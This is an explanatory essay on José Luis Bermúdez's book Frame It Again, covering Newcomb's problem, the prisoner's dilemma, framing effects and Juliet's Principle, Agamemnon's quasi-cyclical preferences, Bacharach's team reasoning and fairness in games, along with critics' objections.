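# José Luis Bermúdez's Frame It Again on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem

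## The two problems and what the book says about them

*Frame It Again* (2020), by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez of Texas A&M University, defends the idea that a rational person can value the same outcome differently under different descriptions. Most psychologists and economists who study decisions regard doing so as a plain mistake. Bermúdez applies the idea to moral dilemmas, self-control, and the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. He thinks framing can explain why cooperating is sometimes rational.

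In Newcomb's problem, one person chooses between boxes that a predictor has already filled. It is relevant here because the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, and Bermúdez has written several papers denying this. Those papers are separate from the book, though the two are easily confused.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's Problem to philosophy in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. The version here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if the prediction was "one box" or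 left it empty if the prediction was "both". The agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already finished, so the column is settled, and in either column taking both pays $1,000 more. An option that does better than its rival in every possible state of the world *dominates* it, and the principle of dominance is to choose the dominating option.

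The argument for taking one box uses expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose, and treat dollars as units of value. Then:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- Both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff, and its expected payoff would still be higher with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than a coin toss.

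Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong when a choice affects which outcome is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. This is a mistake because studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about what the predictor did earlier but has no influence on it.

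Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence of that kind should count. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should weight each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, as in the sums above. According to causal decision theory, the weights should reflect only what the act can causally influence, so the 90% figure is irrelevant. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Nothing the agent does now can alter *q*, so one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

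The usual objection to the causal view is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some of them grant that it would be rational to turn oneself, in advance, into the sort of person who takes one box, but insist that taking one box is still a mistake once the predictor has filled the boxes. The puzzle also arises outside science fiction, wherever a medical condition and an attractive behaviour share a common cause, so that the behaviour is a sign of the condition but does not cause it.

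### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates for Row, and the same is true for Column. If both players defect, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

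Game theorists reach the same result using the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who switches from it to cooperating drops from 2 to −1. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 4 by defecting, and when only one player defects, the other can go from −1 to 2 by defecting too. Randomising between the two moves doesn't produce another equilibrium, because any chance of cooperating lowers a player's average payoff, whatever the other player does.

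The summary of *Fair's Fair* (2020), the book's ninth chapter, describes a best response as a strategy that gives the agent the best outcome "whatever other players end up doing". This could mislead, because strictly it defines a dominant strategy. A best response only has to be best against the particular strategies the others have chosen. Bermúdez uses the term this way in *Against extensionality* (2022), a later article that restates much of the book's case. In the prisoner's dilemma, both definitions pick out the same move, but many other games have equilibria and no dominant strategy.

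In both tables, the bottom row gives a better outcome than the top row in each column. In Newcomb's Problem, a prediction already made determines the column, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of a second player facing the same problem determines it. Lewis and Bermúdez disagree about how much that difference matters.

### Framing effects and the rule they break

A framing effect occurs when the way an option is described changes how someone values it or whether they choose it. The most famous example is the "Asian disease" experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of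 lives saved, while the other read descriptions in terms of deaths.

| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| First group (152 people) | Saves 200 people. 72% chose it | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 28% chose it |
| Second group (155 people) | 400 people die. 22% chose it | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die. 78% chose it |

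If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 is the same result as having 400 die. The two risky programmes are also the same gamble, in which an average of 400 people die, as many as under the certain programme. Yet a large majority chose the safe option under one wording, and a large majority chose the risky option under the other. The standard reading is that people are cautious when outcomes are described as gains and willing to gamble when they are described as losses. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment showed an inconsistency between the groups but not that any individual held both preferences at once.

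Bermúdez opens the book with less well-known cases. Irwin Levin found that people rated the same basketball players more highly when he gave them the percentage of shots made rather than the percentage missed. Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman had 102 business students play a company's negotiator in a dispute with a union. Students who saw the figures as gains were much more likely to settle, while those who saw the same figures as losses were more willing to risk binding arbitration. The basketball case involves no gamble, so attitudes to risk can't fully explain framing effects.

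Framing effects are considered irrational because they violate the extensionality principle, which almost all decision theorists accept. Bermúdez states it as "Preferences, values, and decisions should be unaffected by how outcomes are framed," and calls it Juliet's Principle, after Juliet's remark that a rose would smell as sweet under any other name. If rationality requires following this principle, then every framing effect is irrational, as Tversky and Kahneman concluded in 1986. They also held that people break the principle everywhere, so they gave up on finding a single theory that would both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should.

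Bermúdez disagrees with them only in part. He doesn't defend the answers in the disease experiment. According to a review of the book by the philosopher Viktor Ivanković (Ivanković (2022)), he accepts that people are irrational if they learn that the two versions are equivalent and still refuse to adjust their preferences. But Bermúdez rejects generalizing from such cases to all cases. He is interested in people who know they are looking at a single outcome and still value it in two ways, a pattern he calls quasi-cyclical preferences.

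### What the book contains

In an earlier grant proposal, *The Power of Frames*, Bermúdez argued that bringing in philosophy and the humanities reveals the problems with the orthodox view. The book follows that approach. The first three chapters cover the classic experiments and the behaviour of investors. Chapter 4 explains Juliet's Principle and the standard theory of rational choice behind it. Chapters 5 and 6 present the central argument, which draws on Macbeth, George Orwell in the Spanish Civil War, and especially Agamemnon, the Greek king who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter. Chapter 7 is about temptation, and chapters 8 and 9 are about games. The last two chapters cover public disputes in which the two sides frame an issue differently, and an appendix covers the neuroscience.

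The prisoner's dilemma is an important example in *Frame It Again*, but not its main subject. Bermúdez discusses it in the two chapters on games. The earlier chapters deal with people making decisions on their own, and in chapter 8, *Chickens and Chariot Races*, he turns to situations where the result for each person also depends on what others decide. He takes from the game theorist Michael Bacharach the idea that a player can see a game in an "I"-frame, considering their own payoffs, or in a "we"-frame, considering everyone's. In chapter 9, he asks whether moving from the "I"-frame to the "we"-frame can be rational, and much of the answer depends on fairness. The index lists the prisoner's dilemma between pages 178 and 204, along with several other games, including Chicken and Stag Hunt.

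The index of *Frame It Again* has no entry for Newcomb's problem, David Lewis, or causal or evidential decision theory. It lists Nozick, but for pages 162 and 205, where it also places "symbolic utility" and distributive justice. An index can omit a footnote or a passing remark, but it would be very odd for it to omit a sustained discussion of one of the best-known puzzles in decision theory.

The bibliography suggests a little more interest in Newcomb's problem. It omits Lewis's 1979 paper, Nozick's 1969 paper, and the 2013 paper in which Bermúdez first argued against Lewis. But it lists two 2015 papers by Bermúdez: "Prisoner's dilemma cannot be a Newcomb problem", whose title states the thesis, and a reply to a critic named Walker on "strategic vs. parametric choice" in the two problems. It also includes a 1991 article by Susan Hurley on Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and collective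 action, and Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), in which Nozick returned to Newcomb's problem, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Nozick's idea of symbolic utility also comes from that book, so its inclusion is weak evidence of any interest in Newcomb's problem.

None of this is an argument about Newcomb's problem in *Frame It Again*, and the case against Lewis has to be credited to the papers. The papers and the book are connected in at least one way. In the 2022 article, Bermúdez cites both of the 2015 papers for the claim that classical decision theory is parametric, meaning it deals with choices whose outcomes depend only on what the agent does and on the state of the world. The outcome of a strategic choice also depends on what another rational agent chooses. Bermúdez draws the same distinction at the start of chapter 8 (pp. 164–165),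 before discussing the prisoner's dilemma.

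## The argument from literary cases that framing can be rational

### One act under two descriptions

In the story behind Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet is on its way to Troy when the wind dies and strands it at Aulis. The prophet Calchas blames the goddess Artemis and says the only remedy is for Agamemnon, the Greek commander, to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon agonises over it: "Pain both ways and what is worse?"

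Bermúdez gives the options names. Killing Iphigenia is Following Artemis's Will, but it is also Murdering his Daughter. Refusing to kill her is Failing his Ships and People. He thinks Agamemnon has two preferences:

- He prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People.
- He prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter.

Agamemnon knows that Following Artemis's Will and Murdering his Daughter are the same act, so his preferences are quasi-cyclical. For Bermúdez, asking whether framing effects can be rational means asking whether preferences like these can be rational.

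Bermúdez accepts that there are good reasons to think truly cyclical preferences are irrational. An agent with such preferences might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever option she picks, she would rather have another. If her preferences are also transitive, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, then she prefers A to itself.

For Agamemnon, let *o* be the killing and *r* the refusal. F₁(*o*) is the killing framed as Following Artemis's Will, and F₂(*o*) is the killing framed as Murdering his Daughter. Then his preferences are:

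F₁(*o*) > *r* > F₂(*o*)

These preferences form a line, not a cycle, because he doesn't prefer F₂(*o*) to F₁(*o*). But if you remove the frames, you get *o* > *r* and *r* > *o*, which is as bad as any cycle. The extensionality principle allows you to remove them, so the fact that the preferences form a line doesn't show that they are rational. Bermúdez also needs a reason to think that a rational agent can keep the frames.

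In *Macbeth*, Duncan is both Macbeth's king and his guest. Macbeth prefers Fulfilling his Double Duty to Duncan over Murdering the King, but he also prefers Bravely Taking the Throne over Backing Away from his Resolution. Each option has two names, and no name appears in both preferences, so they don't form a chain as Agamemnon's do. They still conflict once you remove the names, because he prefers sparing Duncan to killing him and also prefers killing him to sparing him.

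Bermúdez also uses a real case, which he takes from the philosopher Frederic Schick. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had the chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot Fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow creature", and he didn't fire. The philosopher Annemarie Kalis writes in *Exploring the limits of decision theory, or refuting it?* that Orwell would rather shoot a Fascist than lower his rifle, but would rather lower his rifle than shoot a fellow human being. Bermúdez thinks Orwell can still see the soldier in both ways after he has decided, and that the frame he didn't act on leaves him with mixed feelings.

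### From careful thinking to conflicting preferences

Put in four steps, the argument is:

1. Before an agent can rank outcomes, she has to work out what they are.
2. The way she describes an outcome affects which reasons she notices.
3. If she is careful, she will therefore look at a hard decision under every description that matters.
4. If she then values one outcome in two ways, her preferences are as rational as the thinking that led to them.

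The argument starts from a limit of standard decision theory, which assumes an agent who already has preferences over a set of outcomes. The theory requires those preferences to be consistent and specifies how to satisfy them, but it doesn't explain where they come from. Agamemnon, however, isn't given a set of outcomes. Bermúdez says that decision-makers "first need to fix the outcomes over which they have preferences" (p. 121), and he thinks rationality applies to this stage too.

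The second step links frames to reasons. Thinking of the killing as murder gives Agamemnon a reason not to do it, while thinking of it as obeying a goddess gives him a reason to do it. Bermúdez thinks emotions largely explain this link. In 2022 he cited psychological research suggesting that emotions vary in many ways besides how strong or pleasant they are. One model has six dimensions, including how certain a person feels and how far they hold others responsible. Different frames could therefore motivate someone in quite different ways. The research is decent support for the idea that frames affect motivation, but it doesn't show that the effect is rational.

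Bermúdez calls the third step the due diligence requirement. If Agamemnon thought only about his duty to Artemis, his preferences would be consistent, but Bermúdez says he would be "missing something very important" about his situation (p. 117), and counts this as a failure of rationality. The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2025), in *Discursive deadlock and the social (media) life of frames*, quotes the general version from the end of the book, which requires "appropriate efforts to understand multiple ways of framing complex decision strategies" (p. 271). The requirement has limits, since Bermúdez says it is irrational to base a frame on false beliefs or to keep it despite contrary evidence, and he doesn't expect anyone to take up the frame of a serial killer.

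Ivanković is not sure that a failure of due diligence is a failure of *rationality*, since it might just be a failure to be thoughtful. Bermúdez answers in the book that it counts as a failure of rationality because it is a failure of thought "in the service of practical reasoning" (p. 122). Ivanković finds this answer thin because Bermúdez never explains what sort of property rationality is.

The fourth step is the weakest. Due diligence might show that Agamemnon should *consider* both descriptions, but it doesn't show that he should still have both preferences afterwards. He could take everything he has learned, including that the goddess demands the death and that the victim is his daughter, and form a single view of whether to sacrifice her. Bermúdez answers that some decisions involve conflicting values that the agent can't bring under a single heading. She can't resolve the conflict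 by ignoring all the frames but one, or by fitting them all into a bigger frame. In such cases, he says, a complex response to a complex situation can be rational.

So the argument needs a claim about values as well as one about careful thinking. Some moral philosophers believe that certain values can't be placed on one scale. Someone who thinks that a rational agent can always weigh her reasons and reach an overall ranking will accept only the first three steps.

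Bermúdez sometimes goes further and suggests that rationality can require quasi-cyclical preferences. Orwell's case doesn't support this very well. As Ivanković points out, Orwell might have thought briefly about both ways of seeing the soldier, found one clearly more compelling, and felt no regret afterwards. Nothing about that response seems irrational.

### Why the disease answers are still irrational

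Bermúdez distinguishes between intensional and ultra-intensional contexts (pp. 98–100). This lets him hold that framing effects can be rational while avoiding the apparent implication that the people in the Asian disease experiment did nothing wrong.

In philosophy, a context is intensional if swapping two names for the same thing can make a difference. Belief is the usual example. Someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens wrote it, if she doesn't know that Twain was Clemens. Once she finds out, she should believe both or neither. Bermúdez thinks the laboratory cases are like this. People may value "25 percent lean" beef and "75 percent fat" beef differently before they notice that these are the same beef, but they should stop once someone points it out. In an ultra-intensional context, the agent knows that two descriptions refer to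 the same outcome, and it can still be rational for her to value it differently under each.

Some evidence suggests that people treat the laboratory cases as mistakes. Bermúdez notes that they typically back away from their answers when told about the framing effect, and that the effect is smaller when they see both versions together. But Agamemnon is aware of both descriptions throughout, and his conflict persists.

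But a preference can't be rational just because it survives. A stubborn person could keep both disease answers too, and Bermúdez doesn't defend that. Whether the preference is rational seems to depend on whether the two descriptions bring out different reasons. "75 percent fat" follows from "25 percent lean" by subtraction, so it adds nothing. "Murdering his Daughter" does add something to "Following Artemis's Will", because you could learn that Agamemnon had obeyed Artemis without learning that anybody had died. Fisher notes that psychologists usually study descriptions they assume are logically equivalent, while Bermúdez also counts descriptions that pick out the same thing only in a particular context.

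This makes it easier to see how both of Agamemnon's frames could be relevant, but it also makes his case look rather different from the ones psychologists had in mind when they called framing effects irrational. Ivanković shares this worry and complains that Bermúdez never settles on one account of what a frame is, but still thinks it makes sense to treat the cases together, because it is common sense that frames highlight some reasons and play down others.

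The disease answers can also be defended without this argument. Kalis describes a study by David Mandel (2013), which suggested that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "*at least* 400 people will die". On that reading, the first programme might save more than 200 of the 600 and the second might save fewer, so it would be sensible to prefer the first. But this defence depends on people thinking the outcomes differ, so it doesn't help with Agamemnon, who knows they are the same.

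### Can Agamemnon ignore the frames?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on Bermúdez's 2022 restatement of the argument. In one of them, *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), Fisher disputes the idea that people have preferences only over framed outcomes. Agamemnon knows that his two frames describe one outcome, "neutrally understood". Fisher argues that if Agamemnon can think about the outcome neutrally, he can also have preferences about it under that neutral description. There is then no good reason to limit his preferences to the framed versions, and his conflicting preferences look incoherent again.

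Bermúdez anticipated something like this. He says that we can't help seeing the objects of choice under some description. We often reason as if the options were undescribed, because the descriptions make no difference, but sometimes they do, and we let them. On this view, "bringing about the death of Iphigenia" is a third description of the act, with no special authority over the other two.

This is a fair reply to part of the objection. You can know that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without having a third, neutral name for the planet, and Agamemnon can know that the sacrifice is the murder in the same way. But the reply doesn't address what he should do. He knows he can't follow Artemis's will without murdering his daughter. He has to choose between killing her and not killing her, so it seems reasonable to ask which he prefers, even if every way of putting the question uses some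 description.

Another commentator thinks that Agamemnon's preferences are *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal"), not quasi-cyclical. Other things equal, he would rather obey Artemis than fail his ships, and would rather fail his ships than murder his daughter. These preferences are consistent, just as you can prefer a cheap flat to an expensive one and a quiet flat to a noisy one, and then find that the only cheap flat is noisy. For Agamemnon, other things aren't equal, because obeying Artemis involves murder. He lacks an overall preference between killing and refusing, which is a familiar kind of hard choice and doesn't break any rule about how descriptions may affect preferences.

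The same commentator argues that framing effects can be rational without violating extensionality, provided that frames count as part of what people choose. F₁(*o*) and F₂(*o*) are then different objects, and a person need not value them equally. This is awkward for Bermúdez, who himself says that the objects of preference are framed outcomes. If he means this strictly, Agamemnon never violates the extensionality principle.

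If any difference in framing creates a new object of choice, however, then "200 saved" and "400 die" are also different objects, and the principle no longer rules out the answers people give in the disease case. To rule them out, its defenders have to say which differences in description count. The obvious suggestion is that a difference counts when it gives the agent a different reason, which is close to Bermúdez's own view. Much of this dispute is therefore about what to call the view, but the "other things equal" reading is a real alternative, because it explains why Agamemnon is torn without attributing two conflicting overall preferences to him.

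The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022), also thinks that quasi-cyclical preferences are the wrong way to represent Agamemnon. He offers two replacements, one for each of two meanings of "preference". The word can refer to which acts are better by the agent's own standards, or it can summarise how the agent is disposed to act. The incomplete preferences in Pettigrew's title leave some pairs of options unranked, because the agent has no settled view about which is better rather than being indifferent between them. This seems a natural description of someone who asks "what is worse?" and can't answer. It only partly supports the orthodox view, since standard expected utility theory assumes that a rational agent can rank any two options.

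### The money pump

Ivanković raises the related doubt that Agamemnon's "preferences" may be just considerations he weighs before deciding. Most of Bermúdez's examples are about people who are struggling to decide, and in the book he never describes quasi-cyclical preferences as *strict* preferences. If they are only considerations, nobody needs to deny that a rational person can have them, because everyone agrees that considerations can conflict.

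If they are preferences that people act on, they face a different problem, the money-pump argument, which is a standard argument against cyclical preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts out with C. She will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has what she started with and is three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle until she has no money left.

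Ivanković suspects that something similar could happen to people with quasi-cyclical preferences, if they act on them and can reverse their choices. Suppose Agamemnon plans to refuse the sacrifice. A trader reminds him about Artemis, and he pays a coin to change his plan to Following Artemis's Will. The trader then reminds him that the victim is his daughter, and he pays another coin to change it back. He now has the plan he started with and two fewer coins. He could protect himself by turning down one of the trades, but then he would not be acting on one of his preferences. The trader can exploit him this way only while he is still planning, because he can't reverse the sacrifice.

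Even without a trader, Agamemnon can't use the ranking to decide what to do. He ranks Following Artemis's Will highest and Murdering his Daughter lowest, but doing the first means doing the second. Something else has to settle which frame he should act on. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who favours cooperating in one frame and defecting in another is in the same position, since she can make only one move.

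### Extending decision theory or replacing it

In a footnote, Ivanković mentions that Fay Niker's 2021 review found it unclear whether Bermúdez wants to extend rational choice theory or replace it. Kalis thinks Bermúdez wants to extend it, but that his arguments might refute it. In the standard theory, expected utility alone explains people's choices and determines which choices are rational. Bermúdez lets an outcome have different utilities in different frames. Kalis says that the frames then do "all the real normative and explanatory work", and that the utilities have only a descriptive role.

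This needs a slight qualification, because the standard theory isn't meant to explain where utilities come from and so can allow frames to shape them. The problem arises when one outcome has two utilities at the same time. Maximising expected utility then gives one answer for each frame, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

Bermúdez's solution is for people to reason *across* frames. In the last part of the book, he describes someone who notices that her opinion depends on her frame, imagines her way into a different one, and keeps both in mind, without any neutral standpoint outside all the frames. Kalis doesn't see how this person could then judge one frame better than another. Bermúdez offers some tests, such as due diligence and avoiding contradictions, but Kalis doesn't think they are enough. Bermúdez also suggests that refusing to consider a frame is irrational when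 the refusal doesn't match a wider, collective repugnance. Kalis objects that a belief isn't right just because many people can't let go of it.

Fisher also has doubts about the second step of the argument. People may describe gun control as "improving public safety" or "curtailing individual rights" to show which side they are on, not because the words reveal a reason to them. Or they may have chosen their words after weighing the reasons on both sides, in which case more due diligence won't change anything. Fisher calls the analysis valuable but "importantly incomplete".

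Both reviewers admire the book despite their objections. Ivanković calls it "very important" and finds the case for rational framing effects very convincing, though he thinks it leaves "frame", "preference" and several other central terms too vague. Kalis finds Bermúdez's picture of how people make decisions plausible, and says the book may lead readers to conclude that decision theory is "beyond saving" as an account of rationality. Neither mentions Newcomb's problem, although Ivanković discusses both chapters on games.

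## Games and experiments: framing and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

### Two ways of reading one table

Agamemnon decides alone. For decisions that involve other people, Bermúdez builds on the work of Michael Bacharach, whose *Beyond Individual Choice* came out in 2006, after his death.

For Bacharach, a frame is the set of concepts a player uses to think about her situation. Bermúdez stresses that the payoff table is the same in the "I"-frame and the "we"-frame, and only different parts of it stand out. In the "I"-frame, Row looks only at the first number in each cell of the prisoner's dilemma, so she defects. In the "we"-frame, she looks at both numbers, which makes team reasoning possible, where she asks which combination of actions is best for the two of them and then does her part.

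This requires a standard for what is best for the group. The simplest one Bacharach considers is Pareto superiority. One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if it makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Mutual cooperation (3, 3) is Pareto-superior to mutual defection (2, 2), but not to (4, −1) or (−1, 4), because each of those is better for one player. To rank mutual cooperation against these outcomes, Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, assume that the group treats its members alike and prefers mutual cooperation if it pays more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. Here that average is 1.5, so mutual cooperation is best for the group, and each player should cooperate.

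The best argument for team reasoning comes from an easier game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low", and get 2 each if they both choose high, 1 each if they both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone chooses high. But under standard game theory, a player has reason to choose high only if she expects the other player to, and the same is true of low. A player who asks "What should we do?" can see immediately that both should choose high. Gold and Sugden think that once we accept this kind of reasoning in Hi-Lo, we need very little more to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

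In Hi-Lo, though, a player who reasons in the I-frame and expects her partner to choose high does best for herself by also choosing high, as the team's plan requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row gains 1 by abandoning the plan. So Hi-Lo is good evidence that people can reason as a team, but it doesn't show that they should when they could gain by reasoning as individuals.

Bacharach thought two features of a game tend to bring the "we"-frame to mind. One is common interests, meaning that some outcome is better for both players than another. The other is strong interdependence, where each player sees that she will do well only if the other does something that ordinary best-response reasoning doesn't guarantee. The prisoner's dilemma has both features, but he expected it to trigger the "we"-frame less reliably than Hi-Lo does, because a player might also notice that her partner could double-cross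 her. He compared the game to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. This would explain why some people find it obvious that cooperating is rational, while others are just as sure that defecting is.

### When the other player may not share the frame

If the prisoner's dilemma is like the duck-rabbit, Row can't assume that Column sees it as she does. Bacharach's *circumspect* team reasoning allows for the possibility that they see it differently. Each player has some chance, *w*, of adopting the "we"-frame, independently of the other. A player who doesn't adopt it defects, while one who does looks for the plan that is best for the group on average, given that the other player may not be following it.

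For example, we can use the earlier table and assume that the group ranks outcomes by total payoff. The plan is "cooperate if you see the game as ours".

| Who adopts the "we"-frame | Chance | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | *w*² | 6 |
| Only one player | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | 3 |
| Neither player | (1 − *w*)² | 4 |

The expected total is 6*w*² + 6*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)², which simplifies to 4 − 2*w* + 4*w*². Mutual defection always gives a total of 4, so the plan is better only when *w* is more than 1/2. If only one player plans to cooperate on seeing the "we"-frame, the expected total is 4 − *w*, which is always worse than mutual defection.

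If *w* is 0.6, the plan has an expected total of 4.24, which is a small gain for the group, and a player who cooperates has a 40% chance of meeting a defector and ending up with −1. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Circumspect team reasoners would cooperate however small *w* was if one player's gain from exploiting the other were large enough that the unequal outcomes were at least as good for the group as mutual defection.

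### From fairness to the "we"-frame

Bermúdez adopts much of this theory but has two complaints about it. One is that Pareto superiority can't capture fairness. When two people divide $10 and use up all the money, no division is Pareto-superior to any other, because one person can get more only if the other gets less. A team reasoner with no other standard therefore has no reason to prefer an even split over giving one person all $10.

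This is a good objection to the simplest form of team reasoning, but according to Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014), Bacharach expected a group's goals to embody principles of fairness as well as respect Pareto superiority. He treated this as a hypothesis to test, not as part of the definition of a group's goals.

Bermúdez also complains that Bacharach explains why people adopt the "we"-frame without showing that it is rational to adopt it. Genocidal mobs think in terms of "we" too. Bacharach would probably have agreed, since he claimed only that if a player identifies with a group and wants to achieve its goal, it is rational for her to do her part. He didn't say that she ought to identify with the group. In his theory she doesn't choose to, because a psychological process determines her frame.

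Bermúdez wants players to be able to reason their way from one frame to the other. His example is the Snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck in a car and each can stay inside or go out and dig.

| | Column stays inside | Column digs |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays inside | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row digs | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Snowdrift is a version of Chicken, which Bermúdez also finds in the chariot race in the *Iliad*. Neither move is dominant, because Row does better by staying inside if Column digs and by digging if Column stays inside. The game has two equilibria in which one person digs while the other stays inside, and a third in which each stays inside with probability 2/3.

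Bermúdez ranks the outcomes as follows, assuming that players in the "we"-frame care about fairness.

| Rank | Row's "I"-frame | "We"-frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Column digs alone | Both dig |
| 2 | Both dig | Either one digs alone |
| 3 | Row digs alone | Both stay inside |
| 4 | Both stay inside | |

Row would rather share the digging than do it all herself. Bermúdez suggests that this is partly because sharing is fairer. But Row may notice that her favourite outcome, in which Column does all the digging, is just as unfair as doing it all herself. If she objects to unfairness when she is the victim, she should also object when Column is. This gives her a reason to adopt the "we"-frame, which ranks shared digging first. She ends up with quasi-cyclical preferences, ranking shared digging above Column's digging alone in one frame and below it in the other.

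The argument is attractive because it starts from something Row already believes. But a player in the "I"-frame, by definition, looks only at her own payoffs. She prefers sharing to digging alone because 2 is more than 1, and she needn't consider fairness. If she does care that sharing is fairer, she is already considering Column's payoff, so she is partly out of the "I"-frame before the argument begins. The argument works best on people who care about fairness but haven't noticed everything that follows from it.

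Ivanković asks why valuing fairness should be part of a theory of rationality. Many people do value it, but that is a descriptive fact, like the ones Bacharach offered. Bermúdez can answer that the reasoning is instrumental, because Row starts with a value she holds and works out what it commits her to. This would make it rational for Row to switch frames, but it gives no reason to a player who doesn't care about fairness. Bermúdez's claim is therefore conditional, as Bacharach's is, but it is still an advance because Row can value fairness before she identifies with any group, so valuing fairness can explain why she comes to identify with one.

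Fairness alone doesn't produce the "we"-frame ranking either. When both players stay inside, they get 0 each, which is equal, but this outcome ranks last. The players must also care about how well off they are. But if they cared only about their total payoff, they would want one person to dig alone, since that gives 5 and sharing the digging gives 4. The ranking therefore depends on a particular mixture of concern for fairness and concern for total payoff.

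### Fairness in the prisoner's dilemma

The same argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Row would rather defect along with Column than cooperate alone, and she might say that it's unfair for Column to profit at her expense. But her favourite outcome is to profit at Column's expense. If she rejects both unequal outcomes as unfair, she is left with 3 each or 2 each, and 3 each is Pareto superior.

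However, acting on this reasoning is riskier for Row in the prisoner's dilemma than in Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, if she digs and Column turns out to be selfish, she gets 1, still more than the 0 she would get by staying inside. In the prisoner's dilemma, if she cooperates and Column defects, she gets −1 when she could have had 2. Her cooperation also helps make the outcome unequal, when defecting would have made it equal. A player who cares about fairness therefore has reason to defect if she expects Column to defect.

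Caring about fairness also raises the threshold for cooperation under circumspect team reasoning. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the group values an outcome at the total payoff minus half the gap between the players. Each unequal outcome is now worth 0.5 instead of 3, and the plan to cooperate beats mutual defection only if *w* is more than 7/9 (about 78%). Caring about fairness may give Row a reason to enter the "we"-frame, but it also makes her less willing, once in that frame, to cooperate with someone who may not have joined her.

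This makes the lack of common knowledge a serious problem for Bermúdez. When Row thinks about fairness, she changes her own frame, not Column's. The simple version of team reasoning assumes common knowledge that both players identify with the group: each does, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Two strangers playing once don't normally have this common knowledge.

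Sugden, who has his own theory of team reasoning, thinks people shouldn't take the risk. Gold explains that in his version, a player does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will do theirs. A public promise or long experience of how people in a population behave could give her that assurance. Anonymous players can't exchange promises, so they would have to rely on experience.

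Bermúdez acknowledges the problem. According to Ivanković's summary, he says that committed team reasoners who are confident about each other would both do their part (p. 181). The book's index also lists the dangers of "unqualified" team reasoning on p. 212, the same page as the workings of the circumspect version. Circumspect reasoning is a sensible response because it lets Row act on a probability when she can't be certain, but she still needs some idea of that probability. Bacharach suggested that seeing a game as "ours" gives a person some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. That's plausible among friends or colleagues, but much less so among strangers.

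### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

The game theorist Ken Binmore has a more basic objection. He thinks anyone who concludes that cooperation is rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Payoffs are supposed to include everything that matters to a player's choice. If Row would feel bad about exploiting Column, her payoff for doing so isn't 4. The table might show how much *money* she would get, but it doesn't describe the game she is playing. If the table includes all her motives, defecting gives her more of what she wants whatever Column does.

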